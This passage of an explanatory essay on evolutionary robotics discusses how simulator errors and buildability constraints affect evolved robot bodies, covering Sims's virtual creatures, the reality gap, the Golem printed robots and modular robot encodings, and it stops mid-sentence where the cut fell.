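# Buildability constraints on evolved robot bodies

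## How robot bodies are evolved, and two ways a design can fail

In evolutionary robotics, a computer program designs robots by a procedure modelled on natural selection. In the early 1990s, research groups in Switzerland and Britain kept the robot's body fixed and evolved only its controller, the program or neural network that drives the motors. Other researchers soon let the program vary the body plan as well, meaning the shapes of the parts and the joints, motors and connections between them. Most of this work uses a physics simulator, which computes how a body would move under given forces, because a single experiment can require tens of thousands of trials and building that many robots would be too expensive.

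However, simulators contain errors, and a procedure that keeps the highest-scoring designs will also keep those that score well because of the errors. One response is a buildability constraint, a rule that limits evolution to bodies that a given set of parts and manufacturing steps can produce. Such a rule clearly makes designs easier to build, but it is less clear whether it stops simulator errors from determining which designs score best.

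### The evolutionary loop

The best-known example of the procedure is the work of Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994) showed animals made of jointed blocks, none of them designed by hand, swimming, jumping and crawling through simulated worlds.

Each creature began as a genotype, the encoded description that mutation changes. Sims used a directed graph, which is a set of nodes joined by arrows. Each node specified a rigid block's dimensions, the type of joint connecting it to its parent block, and how far that joint could turn. Each arrow specified the position, angle and scale at which the next block should attach. To build the creature, or phenotype, the program started at a root node and followed the arrows, adding a block at each step. An arrow from a node back to itself produced a chain of similar segments, and two arrows to the same node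 produced a pair of matching limbs.

The same decoding also produced the controller. Each node held a small network of artificial neurons, so every copied limb had its own copy of the network. The networks took in joint angles, contacts and the direction of a light, and their outputs acted as forces at the joints.

The program then placed the creature in the simulator and gave it a fitness score to use in selection. For swimming, Sims switched off gravity, added viscous resistance against moving surfaces, and measured how far the creature's centre of mass travelled in about ten simulated seconds. Speed late in the trial counted for more than speed at the start, so that a creature couldn't score well with a single strong push. A typical population held 300 creatures. The best fifth survived and their offspring replaced the rest, with the fittest parents producing the most. Some offspring were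 mutated copies of one parent, and others combined the graphs of two. A mutation could resize a block, shift a joint, add a node, redirect an arrow or change a weight in the neural network.

Sims ran this cycle for 50 to 100 generations at a time, or about 30,000 trials at the upper end. A 100-generation run took about three hours on a machine with 32 processors. According to *Aesthetically Evolved Virtual Pets*, a later project that followed his advice, Sims estimated that the physics simulation took more than 95 per cent of the computing time. Many of the resulting creatures were simple paddlers and tail-waggers, and a few were water snakes with many joints.

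The basic loop has changed little since then, but its parts are different. In *Evolutionary Brain-Body Co-Optimization Consistently Fails to Select for Morphological Potential* (2025), each individual is still a body paired with a controller, but the body is now a pattern of cells on a two-dimensional grid, and a mutation alters either the controller or one cell. *Embodied Co-Design for Rapidly Evolving Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, reports that the most widely used arrangement nests one search inside another. The outer search varies the body. For each body, the inner search trains a controller, usually by reinforcement learning, in which the controller improves by trial and error against a numerical reward. The searches are nested because even a small change to a body can make its old controller useless, so a promising new body would look worse than it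 is if tested with the old controller. But both searches use the same simulator, and either can end up relying on its errors.

### The swimmers that gained energy from nothing

Sims met this problem early. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of first-hand accounts with Sims among its many co-authors, describe what happened when he first tried to evolve swimming. His simulator advanced the creatures' motion in small time steps by the Euler method, the simplest form of numerical integration. If h is the length of a step, the method computes

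new position = old position + h × old velocity

new velocity = old velocity + h × old acceleration

and so treats velocity and acceleration as constant until the next step. For ordinary motion that was good enough. With fast motion the errors accumulated, and selection came to favour creatures that rapidly twitched small parts of their bodies. The twitching gave them "free energy" and drove them through the water at speeds no real swimmer of that build could reach.

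A mass m on a frictionless spring of stiffness k shows where such energy can come from. In reality its total energy never changes, but the Euler method multiplies it by 1 + h²k/m at each time step of length h. With steps of a hundredth of a second, a mass that swings once a second gains about 0.4 per cent per step, and one that swings ten times a second gains about 40 per cent. Sims's creatures were more complicated, but the formula fits what he saw, because the gain is largest for light parts and quick motion.

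This is a physics exploit, a way of scoring well that depends on an error in the simulator and would fail in reality. Some unwelcome results come instead from what the experimenter chose to reward. Sims's first land creatures grew tall and fell over, which gave them a high speed. A real body that tall would fall over too, so more accurate physics would not have fixed the problem.

Sims dealt with the swimmers by repairing the simulator. The version he published used a more accurate integration method that estimates its own error and adjusts the step size accordingly. According to Lehman and colleagues, after he had patched this and similar faults, the creatures evolved many other ways of moving that broke no physical law. Sims concluded, however, that evolving creatures will sooner or later exploit any error that leaks energy, even rounding errors. His exploit was easy to spot, because a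 block creature that shoots through the water by trembling looks wrong to anyone. It would be harder to notice that a robot walks a fifth faster than it should.

### Unbuildable bodies and wrongly simulated ones

An attempt to turn one of the repaired swimmers into a robot could have failed in two quite different ways. People often confuse the two when they discuss evolved robots.

The better-known failure is the reality gap, the difference between how a design behaves in simulation and how it behaves when built. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, measured it on a four-legged robot assembled from a commercial kit. The body was fixed, only two numbers in the controller evolved, and fitness was the distance covered in ten seconds. Over ten runs, the best controllers averaged 1,294 mm in simulation but 411 mm on the real robot, where the standard deviation (425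 mm) exceeded the mean. The simulator modelled slipping feet poorly, and it was less accurate for unstable gaits than for steady ones because small errors grow quickly when a robot is always close to toppling.

Part of the reality gap comes from simulator inaccuracies that would affect any design, rather than from exploits. *Learning Directed Locomotion in Modular Robots with Evolvable Morphologies* (2020) lists slack in the physical joints, floor friction that changes as the robot moves, and the weight of cables and batteries, all of which are hard to model. Selection makes the gap worse because robots evolved in simulation tend to become finely tuned to the simulator, including the places where it differs from the real world, as *Evolved embodied phase coordination enables robust quadruped robot locomotion* (2019) notes. An engineer who knows where a simulator is weak will usually avoid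 those places, but an optimisation algorithm, as Mouret and colleagues point out, has no reason to. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey, still calls the problem very complex and sets out directions for future research.

A design can also fail because the robot can't be built and tested. In *Practical hardware for evolvable robots*, Angus, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) draw on their experience with the Autonomous Robot Evolution project, which aimed to print and assemble evolved robots without human help. In a simulator, they note, energy is limitless, parts need no inner workings, and robots appear without being assembled. They therefore distinguish two sets of bodies. The evolvable phenotype space contains every body that a given genetic encoding can produce. The viable phenotype space is the subset of these bodies that "can be implemented and reliably evaluated in hardware",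 given the limits of manufacturing and of the components.

The word "reliably" matters in that definition because a body that can be assembled may still fall outside the viable space. One of their examples is a leg with several powered joints in a chain. Current for the outermost joint passes through every cable on the way, and each cable lowers the voltage by the current times the cable's resistance (Ohm's law, V = IR). A motor under load may draw five to ten times the current of an idling one. If the voltage at any of the robot's microcontrollers falls below a threshold, even for a moment, it resets and the robot malfunctions. In simulation, the leg can have as many joints as the genotype specifies.

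Angus and colleagues distinguish the reality gap from the difference between the evolvable and the viable space. In their account, the reality gap is a difference in behaviour, which a more faithful simulator can in principle narrow. The other difference concerns whether the robot can exist and run at all, which no improvement to the simulator changes. This distinction seems right, though the same physical effect can cause either problem. A small voltage drop only makes a motor respond differently from its simulated counterpart, which is a reality gap, while a larger one stops the robot. A programmer could add the cables and battery to the simulation and give overloaded robots a score of zero. This would steer the search away from those designs, but it would amount to a buildability constraint and would not change how much power the real battery can supply.

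Viability also depends on the parts used, so a different battery or a thinner motor changes which designs are viable. In *Evolving Dexterous Robots from Scratch* (2026), for instance, a program puts a motor at every joint of an evolved design and rejects the design if the motors do not all fit inside the body. Some of the rejected designs would pass with smaller motors.

The two problems are independent, so a design can have either, both or neither. We cannot compare a simulation with hardware if the body cannot exist, so for such a body "simulated correctly" has to mean that the simulated motion is what real physics would produce if the body and its joint forces existed.

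| | Simulated correctly | Simulated wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| **Buildable** | The quadruped of Mouret and colleagues with one of the gaits that covered more than 900 mm both in simulation and on the floor | The same quadruped with the gaits that won in simulation: 1,294 mm there, 411 mm in reality |
| **Not buildable** | A walker whose blocks obey the laws of mechanics but are too thin to hold their motors | Sims's twitching swimmers: solid blocks with no motor or battery inside, driven by energy from an integration error |

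Only designs in the top left cell can transfer, meaning that they can be built and will then behave as they did in simulation. With a better simulator, designs in the right column no longer score well for motion they could not produce, but designs in the bottom row still cannot be built. A buildability constraint removes the bottom row, but its effect on the top right cell is less clear. The quadruped was made from standard parts and was clearly buildable, yet its winning gaits lost about two thirds of their distance on the real floor. This shows that buildability does not guarantee a correct simulation, but it does not show whether a freely evolved body would have done worse, because the body never varied.

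Buildability rules may also prevent some physics exploits. An exploit may need a body that no workshop could make, such as a swimmer with tiny limbs that tremble at any speed the controller sets, and a rule that excludes the body also excludes the exploit. Wang and colleagues make the related point that constraints can discourage overuse of the simulator, though they mean limits on behaviour, such as what a motor can deliver, more than limits on shape. Whether restricting the body stops exploits better than improving the simulator does is an open question. The restriction is also likely to hamper the search. The space of viable bodies is smaller than the space of evolvable ones, and Angus and colleagues describe regions of workable robots separated by stretches of unworkable ones, which the search has to get around. A good body may lie on the far side of such a stretch.

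Researchers have addressed these failures in three ways. Some evolve only bodies that they can build. Sims proposed this as a next step in 1994, and Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack did it in 2000 with the printed Golem robots. Others make the simulation more accurate or keep the search away from designs that it models inaccurately. A third group lets bodies evolve freely and makes them buildable afterwards, as Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) do in *Creating manufacturable blueprints for coarse-grained virtual robots*.

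## Evolving only printable parts: the Golem project

An obvious way to keep evolution from producing unbuildable bodies is to give it only parts that exist. Jordan Pollack's laboratory at Brandeis University first did this with Lego bricks, from which Funes and Pollack evolved static structures in 1998. Each genotype was a branching expression in the programming language Lisp. The program mutated and recombined these expressions, checking that each result still described a valid Lego structure. A structure could join the population only if it was stable in the simulator, with a safety margin of 0.2. The program then printed an assembly plan for a person to follow. *Computer Evolution of Buildable Objects* describes a crane whose arm the program evolved. The researchers designed its rotating base and entered it as a set of constraints, and the finished crane lifted a half-kilogram roll of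 solder.

Simulating a static structure leaves some room for error, because the simulator only has to predict whether the bricks will hold, and a mistake does no harm if the structure is somewhat stronger than it needs to be. But a person still had to put the bricks together, and the evolved parts did not move by themselves. *Computer Creativity in the Automatic Design of Robots* (Pollack, Hornby and colleagues, 2003) presents the Lego structures as the first of three generations of work. In the second, Golem (Genetically Organized Lifelike Electro Mechanics), Pollack and Hod Lipson evolved moving robots and 3D-printed their bodies.

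Lipson and Pollack (2000) argue in *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms* that robots are limited to toys, weapons and industrial systems such as cash machines because teams of engineers design each one by hand, and only mass production can recover the expense. Lipson and Pollack wanted to produce varied robots that work in the real world, quickly and cheaply, and argued that this requires automating both design and manufacture. The design program therefore has to account for what the factory can make, because having an engineer rework every evolved design would bring back the expense of designing by hand.

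Lipson and Pollack built the buildability constraint into the design space. The program could only add, change and remove bars, motors and artificial neurons, and they wrote that the printer could produce any body made of those parts. In the terms that Angus and colleagues introduced much later, the aim was to make the evolvable and the viable phenotype space the same. The search would then never have to pass through unbuildable designs to reach a good one.

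### Bars, neurons and two hundred empty robots

A Golem genotype consisted of four lists of numbers:

vertex = x, y, z

bar = first vertex, second vertex, relaxed length, stiffness

neuron = threshold, weights of its connections to all neurons

actuator = bar, neuron, range of the bar's length

A vertex is a point where bars meet. Every connection is a ball joint, so the bars can swivel. An entry in the actuator list turns an ordinary bar into a linear motor whose length follows the output of the chosen neuron. The robots had no sensors, so they could repeat a pattern of movement but could not react to their surroundings.

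Evolution began with 200 robots that had no bars and no neurons at all. Fitness was the straight-line distance that a robot's centre of mass moved during 12 cycles of its neural network. The program picked parents with a probability proportional to their fitness, mutated a copy, simulated it, and put it in the place of a randomly chosen member of the population. There was no recombination of two parents. The mutations and their probabilities were:

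| Mutation | Probability |
|---|---|
| Slightly change the length of a bar or the weight of a connection between neurons | 0.10 |
| Add or remove a small dangling bar or an unconnected neuron | 0.01 |
| Split a vertex in two and add a small bar, or split a bar in two and add a vertex | 0.03 |
| Attach a neuron to a bar, or detach it | 0.03 |

Every offspring had to carry at least one mutation. If each row of the table is one independent draw, all four produce no mutation about 84 per cent of the time (0.90 × 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.97), so nearly every offspring differed from its parent by a single change. Most of these changes were small adjustments to a length or a weight.

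Each run lasted 300 to 600 generations and simulated roughly 100,000 robots. Several tens of generations usually passed before any robot moved. Without sensors, a robot can move only if its neural network produces a changing output on its own, for example through two neurons that drive each other in a loop, and one of those neurons is attached to a bar. None of these features raises the score until all of them are present, so early selection could not favor robots that had only some of them.

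Lipson and Pollack tried other ways of choosing parents and robots to replace, with equivalent results. They noticed that when the program ran on 16 processors in parallel, simple robots finished their simulations sooner and so reproduced more often. This unintentionally favoured simplicity, whether or not simple robots travelled further.

### The case for small parts

Any set of parts limits what evolution can find. Lipson and Pollack argued that the limit is loosest when the parts are as elementary as possible. Smaller components build in fewer of their designer's assumptions about what a robot should look like, and they combine in more ways. A fabrication process that handles only a few elementary parts can also be more systematic and still make very different bodies. As a theoretical extreme, Lipson and Pollack imagined a search whose building blocks are atoms, assembled by a nanoscale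 manipulator and constrained only by the laws of physics. Its design space would contain everything that anyone could manufacture.

Lipson and Pollack argued that earlier projects with larger components and more limited architectures had reached acceptable solutions faster but had truncated the design space. They cite Sims's creatures as an example of such an architecture. Each of Sims's blocks attaches to one parent block, so the body is always a tree, without closed loops. A tree joins four points with only three links, so it cannot represent a tetrahedron, the simplest rigid framework in three dimensions, which has four points and six bars.

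Trusses, or frameworks of bars, can also form joints that nobody specified. By a rule that goes back to James Clerk Maxwell, a framework with n freely swivelling joints needs at least 3n − 6 bars to be rigid, so the tetrahedron, with four joints, needs all six of its bars. Removing one leaves two triangles that share an edge and fold about it as a hinge. A linear motor in place of the missing bar can open and close the hinge. The Golem genotype had no entry for a hinge, but evolution could make one out of bars, and could make sliding and planar joints the same way.

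One of the evolved robots was symmetrical, although nothing in the program specified or rewarded symmetry. This gives some support to the claim that using small parts builds few assumptions into a design. Lipson and Pollack suggest that symmetrical machines tend to move in a straight line and so cover more net distance. In Sims's system, by contrast, the encoding made matching limbs easy to produce.

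Golem provides the strongest case for building the constraint into the design space. If the permitted parts are small enough, evolution can produce more than a few familiar robots, and the printer can make every design that results. But small parts also lengthen the search. Golem spent tens of generations on motionless robots as a result, and the finished machines typically had only about 20 building blocks, some of them redundant. Lipson and Pollack did not run the same task with larger components, so their account of the trade-off rests on comparing Golem with other people's projects, which differed from it in many other ways.

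The parts were also less elementary than atoms or even plastic, because people had designed the linear motors and ball joints before evolution started.

### From points and lines to plastic

The evolved body consisted only of points and lines, so a conversion program gave it solid form by combining ready-made models of a generic bar, a ball joint and a motor housing. A commercial 3D printer then built the body in thermoplastic, layer by layer. It printed each ball inside its socket and connected the moving parts with thin plastic supports that snapped at the first movement. The three robots that Lipson and Pollack built took 12, 18 and 22 hours to print. Standard stepper motors went into the printed housings, and a microcontroller ran the evolved neural network.

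The simulation already used cylindrical bars with their true diameters and the stiffness, density and strength of the printer's plastic. Converting a design for printing therefore did not require inventing joints or thickening limbs, so it was less likely to change how the robot would move than converting a body designed without these constraints. Lipson and Pollack add that successful designs seemed to tolerate changes in bar length, which should also help them tolerate small printing errors.

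How much of this was automatic depends on which steps are counted. Lipson and Pollack wrote in 2000 that, apart from snapping in the motors, the only human work was specifying in the simulation what kind of universe could be manufactured. Lipson, Bongard and colleagues (2006), in *Evolutionary Robotics for Legged Machines*, recalled having to insert the wires, logic, batteries and motors by hand. Cellucci, MacCurdy, Lipson and colleagues (2017), in *1D Printing of Recyclable Robots*, called the Golem robots "partially fabricated automatically". The wires and batteries matter because the genotype had no entries for them. Evolution chose among bodies that the printer could produce, and people then had to make those bodies into complete robots. This evidently worked for robots with a few motors and no sensors, but Golem's constraint did not cover the electrical limits that Angus and colleagues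 describe.

### Three robots and how far they went

All the gaits that Lipson and Pollack describe are slow, and most work by pushing or dragging part of the body against the floor. Their tetrahedron robot moves forward with a hinge-like motion, pushing a central bar against the ground. The arrow, the symmetrical machine, has a network of seven neurons that drives a central motor in exact opposition to two side motors. The two limbs push while the central body draws in, and then they swap. The pusher holds its body off the floor and presses a motorised bar straight down, which moves it forward like a ratchet. It also drags a few apparently useless bars, which may help keep it stable.

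Other robots, shown only in simulation in the article, rested the body on the floor and moved it forward by thrusting a left and a right limb in turn. Some slid sideways like crabs. Others shifted their balance to move the point of greatest friction from side to side, and crept forward as they rocked.

The three printed robots were smaller than their simulated versions, so Lipson and Pollack scaled up the measured distances. The last column below shows the scaled distance divided by the simulated distance.

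| Robot | Simulated (cm) | Built, scaled up (cm) | Built, as measured (cm) | Built ÷ simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 38.5 | 38.4 | 35 | 99.7% |
| Arrow | 59.6 | 22.5 | 18 | 37.8% |
| Pusher | 85.1 | 23.4 | 15 | 27.5% |

The tetrahedron's result is about as good as anyone could hope for, but the other two robots covered less than half their simulated distance. In simulation the tetrahedron was the slowest of the three, and the pusher travelled more than twice as far. On the real floor the tetrahedron was the fastest by a wide margin. Someone who relied on the simulator to choose a single robot to print would have chosen the pusher, which covered only about 60 per cent of the tetrahedron's distance on the real floor.

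The reversal could easily be due to chance, because there were only three robots. If simulated distance were unrelated to real distance, the robot that came last in simulation would still come first in reality one time in three. Lipson and Pollack give a single distance for each robot, without a measure of variation between trials, and they do not explain how they chose these three from the successful designs.

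The scaling also adds some uncertainty. The measured distances imply that the tetrahedron was printed at about 91 per cent of its design size, the arrow at 80 per cent and the pusher at 64 per cent. Scaling up the distances assumes that a smaller copy moves the same fraction of its own size in each cycle. This is a fair approximation for slow crawling, but standard motors do not shrink with the body, so they may have weighed relatively more in the smaller robots. The pusher, which differed most from its simulated size, also had the greatest loss. Without the correction, the tetrahedron still comes first, and the order of the three robots is the reverse of their order in simulation.

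Lipson and Pollack attribute the losses mainly to limbs slipping on the surface, which implies that the simulator's friction model was unrealistic. This is plausible because the robots pushed themselves along, which requires the pushing limb to grip while other parts slide. If the limb slips, some of the stroke is wasted. Lipson and Pollack do not explain why the tetrahedron did not have this problem.

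The safety margin that protected the Lego structures would not easily have helped here, because extra friction can help one gait and stop another, whereas extra strength never makes a brick arm fall. A rule about bars and joints also does not make the simulation of friction between the robot and the floor more accurate. The losses resemble those of Mouret and colleagues' kit-built quadruped, although the robots and simulators differ too much for a close comparison. The arrow and the pusher certainly did no better for having evolved from printable parts.

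Lipson and Pollack nevertheless maintain that in all three cases the physical robot moved by the same mechanical and control principles as the simulated one. This claim about mechanism is reasonable. The arrow's limbs pushed while its body drew in, and the pusher ratcheted itself along. None of the three depended on something physically impossible, like the energy that Sims's swimmers drew from an integration error. But evolution had selected these robots for distance, and two of the three physical robots did not travel as far as their simulated versions. Lipson and Pollack's broader statement that the machines "faithfully reproduced their virtual ancestors' behaviour" fits the tetrahedron much better than the other two.

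HPCwire's *Science & Engineering News* (2000) gave a generous account of the results, reporting Pollack as saying that the eight-inch robots had crawled across a tabletop exactly as the computer had bred them to do. He said this behavior was not so surprising and emphasized instead that the robots were "autonomously designed and manufactured".

### Parts, slow motion and noise

Golem combined the buildability constraint with two other safeguards, a simulator restricted to slow movements and added random noise. Nobody tested the three separately, so it is unclear how much the buildability constraint contributed to the absence of any gross exploit.

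The simulator was quasi-static, meaning that it treated every frame of motion as statically balanced. To find the next frame it did not compute forces and accelerations, as Sims's simulator did. It looked for a position in which the robot would rest. Lipson and Pollack defined an energy with contributions from the elasticity of the bars, from gravity and from collisions. With the textbook formulas for springs and weight, that energy would be

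energy = sum over bars of ½k(ℓ − L)² + sum over masses of mgz + penalty for overlap

where k is a bar's stiffness, ℓ its current length and L its relaxed length, m is a mass, g the acceleration due to gravity and z the height of the mass. The penalty grows as parts of the robot sink into each other or into the floor. In each cycle the neural network changed the lengths of the motorised bars, in increments of at most one centimetre. The program then moved the vertices little by little in whatever direction lowered the energy, until it could fall no further, and the result was the new frame. The model also included static friction. The method copes well with trusses, which can contain loose bars or snap suddenly from one shape into another.

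This calculation does not include velocity, so a robot carries no momentum from one frame to the next. It can crawl, and it can walk if it stays balanced throughout. It cannot jump, because a body in mid-air is not at rest. Nor can it run with a gait in which all its feet leave the ground, or use a limb's momentum to complete a swing. Golem's evolution could not discover such gaits however good its printed parts were. Lipson and Pollack accepted this limit deliberately, reasoning that slow motion is simpler to transfer reliably and still allows crawling and walking.

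The choice also ruled out the exploit of Sims's swimmers, because a simulation without velocities has no integration errors to turn into energy. Printable parts would not have provided this protection. The earlier formula for the Euler method, in which the energy of a mass on a spring grows by a factor of 1 + h²k/m at each step of length h, makes the point. If we treat a straight bar as its whole mass on a spring with the bar's lengthwise stiffness, then

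k/m = E/(ρL²)

where E is the stiffness of the material, ρ its density and L the length of the bar. The thickness cancels out. Golem's plastic had E = 0.896 GPa and ρ = 1,000 kg/m³, so for a bar ten centimetres long k/m is about 90 million per second squared. With a time step of a hundredth of a second, the bar's energy would grow about 9,000-fold at every step. Even with steps a thousand times shorter it would grow by 0.9 per cent per step, and there would be 100,000 steps in a second. A perfectly buildable bar, in other words, can be a prolific source of false energy in a badly integrated simulation. A better integration method would have dealt with the problem as well, as it did for Sims, but in Golem it was the quasi-static simulator that did so.

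Noise kept the simulated robot from settling into an unstable balance, like a pencil standing on its point. It was also meant to compensate for some of the difference between simulation and reality by keeping evolution from relying on exact details of the simulator. Other researchers had used noise for this second purpose in the 1990s, with robots whose controllers evolved but whose bodies did not. In Golem, the arrow and the pusher slipped despite the noise. Random disturbances can compensate for small errors in either direction, but they help less when the friction model is consistently wrong in one direction, which may have been the case here.

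Measuring what the parts contributed would require evolving the same bars and motors in a simulator with momentum, or evolving unrestricted bodies in the quasi-static simulator, and comparing the results. Unrestricted bodies are hard to print, but researchers could check their simulated motion against a more accurate simulator. The Golem project ran neither trial. The buildability constraint certainly made the robots printable without redesign, but the three robots do not show whether it also prevented exploits that the quasi-static simulator and the noise would have allowed.

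In 2006, Lipson and colleagues gave the simulator much of the credit for Golem's success. They cited Golem as a case where the simulation was so faithful that what worked in the computer also worked in reality, but added that this is possible only for some kinds of locomotion, such as quasi-static motion. They thought an equally predictive simulator for fast motion was unlikely, because the dynamics of machines are chaotic and small variations in many parameters can change the outcome. Even if one existed, they thought, an accurate model would be very laborious to make, or impossible if the robot's future environment is unknown. Even quasi-static motion was less predictable than this suggests, since the pusher's simulated distance was more than three and a half times the real one.

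Golem's simulator was unusual at the time because it did not model momentum. Taylor and Massey, in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers for Physically Simulated Creatures* (2001), list Golem beside several projects that used MathEngine, a commercial physics engine that did. Those projects could evolve swimmers as well as crawlers. Lipson and Pollack evolved only crawlers, but they built physical versions of them.

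The project's influence has lasted. Robohub's *robot bodies and how to evolve them* begins its review of evolved physical robots with Golem, which it treats as a landmark. The review ends with RoboGen, an open-source system from the Swiss university EPFL that uses printable parts made to fit servo-motors. In the reviewer's opinion, RoboGen was still conceptually close to Golem.

In Lipson's later work with Cellucci and colleagues, each robot starts as a straight aluminium wire with motor modules at regular intervals. Each module contains a motor, a battery and a wireless microcontroller, and a machine bends the wire into the evolved shape. People no longer have to fit motors into a finished body, but evolution has to work with a much larger component than a bar. The team also used a different simulator, the Open Dynamics Engine, which does model momentum. They ran controlled tests to set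 its friction, motor torque, motor speed and material density so that simulated and real robots would behave as similarly as possible.

They handled buildability differently too. A Golem genotype could describe only bars and joints, whereas a sequence of bends in a wire may well collide with the machine that makes them. The program skips some of the offending bends, and for the rest the score takes account of manufacture:

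score = distance × (1 − bending torque) × compactness ÷ (1 + number of collisions)

A robot whose wire would hit the printer twice during folding keeps only a third of its score. Evolution can pass through such a design on the way to a better one, which would be impossible under a strict rule that rejected any design with a collision. Cellucci and colleagues still restricted movement. For a robot that travels along a pipe, they reduced the swing of the motors because a violent swing might have thrown the robot off the pipe, and their simulation did not model the fall.

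## Evolving arrangements of prefabricated modules

The wire robots of Cellucci and colleagues had one large component that evolution could not change, the motor module. Modular robots consist almost entirely of prefabricated modules, often with their own motors, that connect to each other in a fixed number of ways. Evolution determines how many modules to use, where each one attaches and how it moves, but not the design of any part.

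In this approach, evolution arranges modules that already exist. Researchers can weigh a module, measure its motor and test its connectors before the search begins, then use those measurements for every robot that contains it. If the connectors are reusable, the same modules can go into one robot after another. Some projects use modules less strictly. Brodbeck and colleagues had a robot arm glue cubes together, and the Autonomous Robot Evolution project combined ready-made motors and sensors with printed frames.

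### A robot as a tree of modules

The usual genotype is a tree in which one module is the root and every other module attaches to exactly one parent. In *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs*, Yu, Matthews and colleagues (2025) describe each connection with four whole numbers: the parent module, the attachment point on the parent, the attachment point on the child, and the angle at which the child sits. A robot with five modules has four connections, so 16 numbers describe its body.

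Other modules can be described with fewer numbers. *Centralized and Decentralized Control in Modular Robots and Their Effect on Morphology* (2022) uses EMERGE, a module that works as a motorised hinge. It has one male face at its base and three female faces on its top and sides. Male faces connect only to female ones, so each module attaches to its parent by its base and can have up to three children.

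The hardware allows every connection in such a genotype. A mutation can add a module to a free face, remove a branch, or move a module to another face or angle, and the result is still a tree of matching connectors.

A small example shows how many robots a tree can encode. Suppose that each module has three free faces, and that a child can attach to any of them in four orientations, a quarter turn apart. With two modules, the second has three possible faces and four orientations, which gives 12 robots. With three modules, there are two cases. Both children can sit on the root, which leaves three ways to choose their two faces, or the third module can sit on the second, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 ways. Each of these 12 arrangements has 4 × 4 combinations of orientations, so there are 192 robots. For n modules,

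encoded robots = arrangements × 4ⁿ⁻¹

| Modules | Arrangements | Combinations of orientations | Encoded robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 12 | 16 | 192 |
| 4 | 55 | 64 | 3,520 |
| 5 | 273 | 256 | 69,888 |

The number of different bodies is somewhat lower than the number of genotypes. Some genotypes describe the same shape, because a hinge rotated by half a turn bends about the same axis in the opposite direction. Others describe impossible shapes, in which two modules would occupy the same space. For example, if five cubic modules form a chain in one plane and each attaches to the left side of the one before it, the fifth ends up in the same place as the first.

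Yu and colleagues make a similar count for their own module, which has 18 docks. Any dock can connect to any other in three orientations, so two distinguishable modules could join in 18 × 18 × 3 = 972 ways. In 144 of these the modules get in each other's way, which leaves 828. But the modules are identical, so this count includes most robots twice. The exceptions are the 42 robots in which both modules use the same dock. There are therefore (828 + 42) ÷ 2 = 435 different two-module robots. For n modules, Yu and colleagues estimate 864ⁿ⁻¹ ÷ n robots, or about 100 billion when n is five.

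Collisions are more common with these modules than the small example suggests. When Yu and colleagues generated trees at random, 70.3 per cent could reach a neutral pose, with every joint at zero, without parts of the robot colliding. They discarded the rest. This check needs only geometry, so it does not depend on the accuracy of the simulated physics.

Like Sims's block creatures, a robot encoded as a tree also cannot contain a closed loop, even if its connectors would allow one.

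### Making the trees easier to search

A genotype that always produces a buildable robot may still be hard to improve. In a tree encoding, a change near the root moves everything attached further out, so a single mutation can ruin a working gait. Faíña, Souto and colleagues write in *From Virtual Creatures to Feasible Robots* that tree encodings make the search space highly deceptive, meaning that the improvements easiest to find often lead away from the best designs.

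One remedy is to evolve a program that builds the tree. Hornby, Lipson and Pollack (2003), in *Generative Representations for the Automated Design of Modular Physical Robots*, used Lindenmayer systems, which are sets of rewriting rules first devised to describe how plants grow. A simplified example would be

body(n) → a segment with a left leg and a right leg, followed by body(n − 1)

leg → hinge, hinge

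When expansion starts from body(3) and stops at zero, these rules produce three segments and six legs, for a total of 15 modules. Adding a third hinge to the second rule lengthens all six legs, whereas a genotype that lists every module separately would need six matching mutations. Hornby and colleagues compiled each evolved program into an assembly procedure. A simulated constructor carried out the procedure, and a physics simulator then scored the robot.

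Hornby, Lipson and Pollack had already used the method to produce physical robots that moved in two dimensions, in *Evolution of Generative Design Systems for Modular Physical Robots* (2001). They claimed that automatic design can reach greater complexity only if its designs reuse modules, by which they meant assemblies such as legs as well as the basic units. They added that reuse makes testing and construction more efficient. In a doctoral thesis, Veenstra later found that a generative encoding was better than a direct one at evolving simulated modular robots for locomotion.

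Reuse helps the search, but it does not make the simulator more accurate. If the simulation of one leg's grip on the floor is wrong, the simulation of all six will probably be wrong too.

Another remedy is to change the modules. In *An Evolution Friendly Modular Architecture to Produce Feasible Robots*, Faíña, Bellas and colleagues (2015) asked what a set of modules needs for evolution to use it well. They chose several types of module, each with many connection faces. A robot can then extend an arm with one telescopic module, instead of several identical hinges working together. The many faces also give each mutation more places to attach a module. In *From Virtual Creatures to Feasible Robots*, the group used four types of motorised module, including sliding, telescopic and rotating ones, and allowed up to 16 modules in a robot. Robots had to travel a minimum distance, and those that did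 scored higher the fewer modules they used.

On a flat floor, most of the evolved robots dragged their base or other modules along while sliding and telescopic modules pushed. Faíña and colleagues remark that this gait was feasible but useless on most real ground. They responded by testing the robots on five uneven floors, chosen at random, rather than by banning certain bodies. The robots then began to lift their bases, at least for a few moments, and one turned its whole base over and over like a wheel. When the robots also had to carry a load without dropping it, most kept the base roughly level.

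A real robot on a smooth floor could drag itself in the same way, so the dragging robots were not exploiting a flaw in the simulated physics. They resemble Sims's falling towers, and the remedy was a better test of performance. Another experiment shows the benefit of simulating a module's known limits. In a wall-painting task, the rotating module had limited torque, and some evolved arms had two opposing branches that balanced each other, so the module could turn them.

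The physical evidence from this project is thin. The group had built only a few modules and could test only simple bodies. Faíña and colleagues report that all of these bodies were easy to assemble and worked, but they give no measured distances to compare with the simulation.

### Thirty robots held together by magnets

The EMERGE project produced much better evidence on transfer. Moreno and Faiña (2021), in *EMERGE Modular Robot*, ran evolution 30 times, with 25,000 evaluations per run, and built the best robot from each run. Each robot had a passive base and EMERGE hinges. A hinge is about eight centimetres long and weighs 196 grams. The version they used costs about 100 euros and takes half an hour to build.

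Magnets hold the modules together, and electrical contacts in the connectors carry power and commands from one module to the next. A connector withstands a steady torque of up to 1.2 newton metres, and less when it vibrates. The motor can produce 1.8 newton metres, so a module working at full strength could pull its own connection apart. The connection is deliberately weak so that if two limbs collide, the magnets detach before anything breaks, and someone can put the robot back together.

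Moreno and Faiña included this behaviour in the simulation. A simulated connection broke if its load exceeded one newton metre more than seven times in a row, and fitness was

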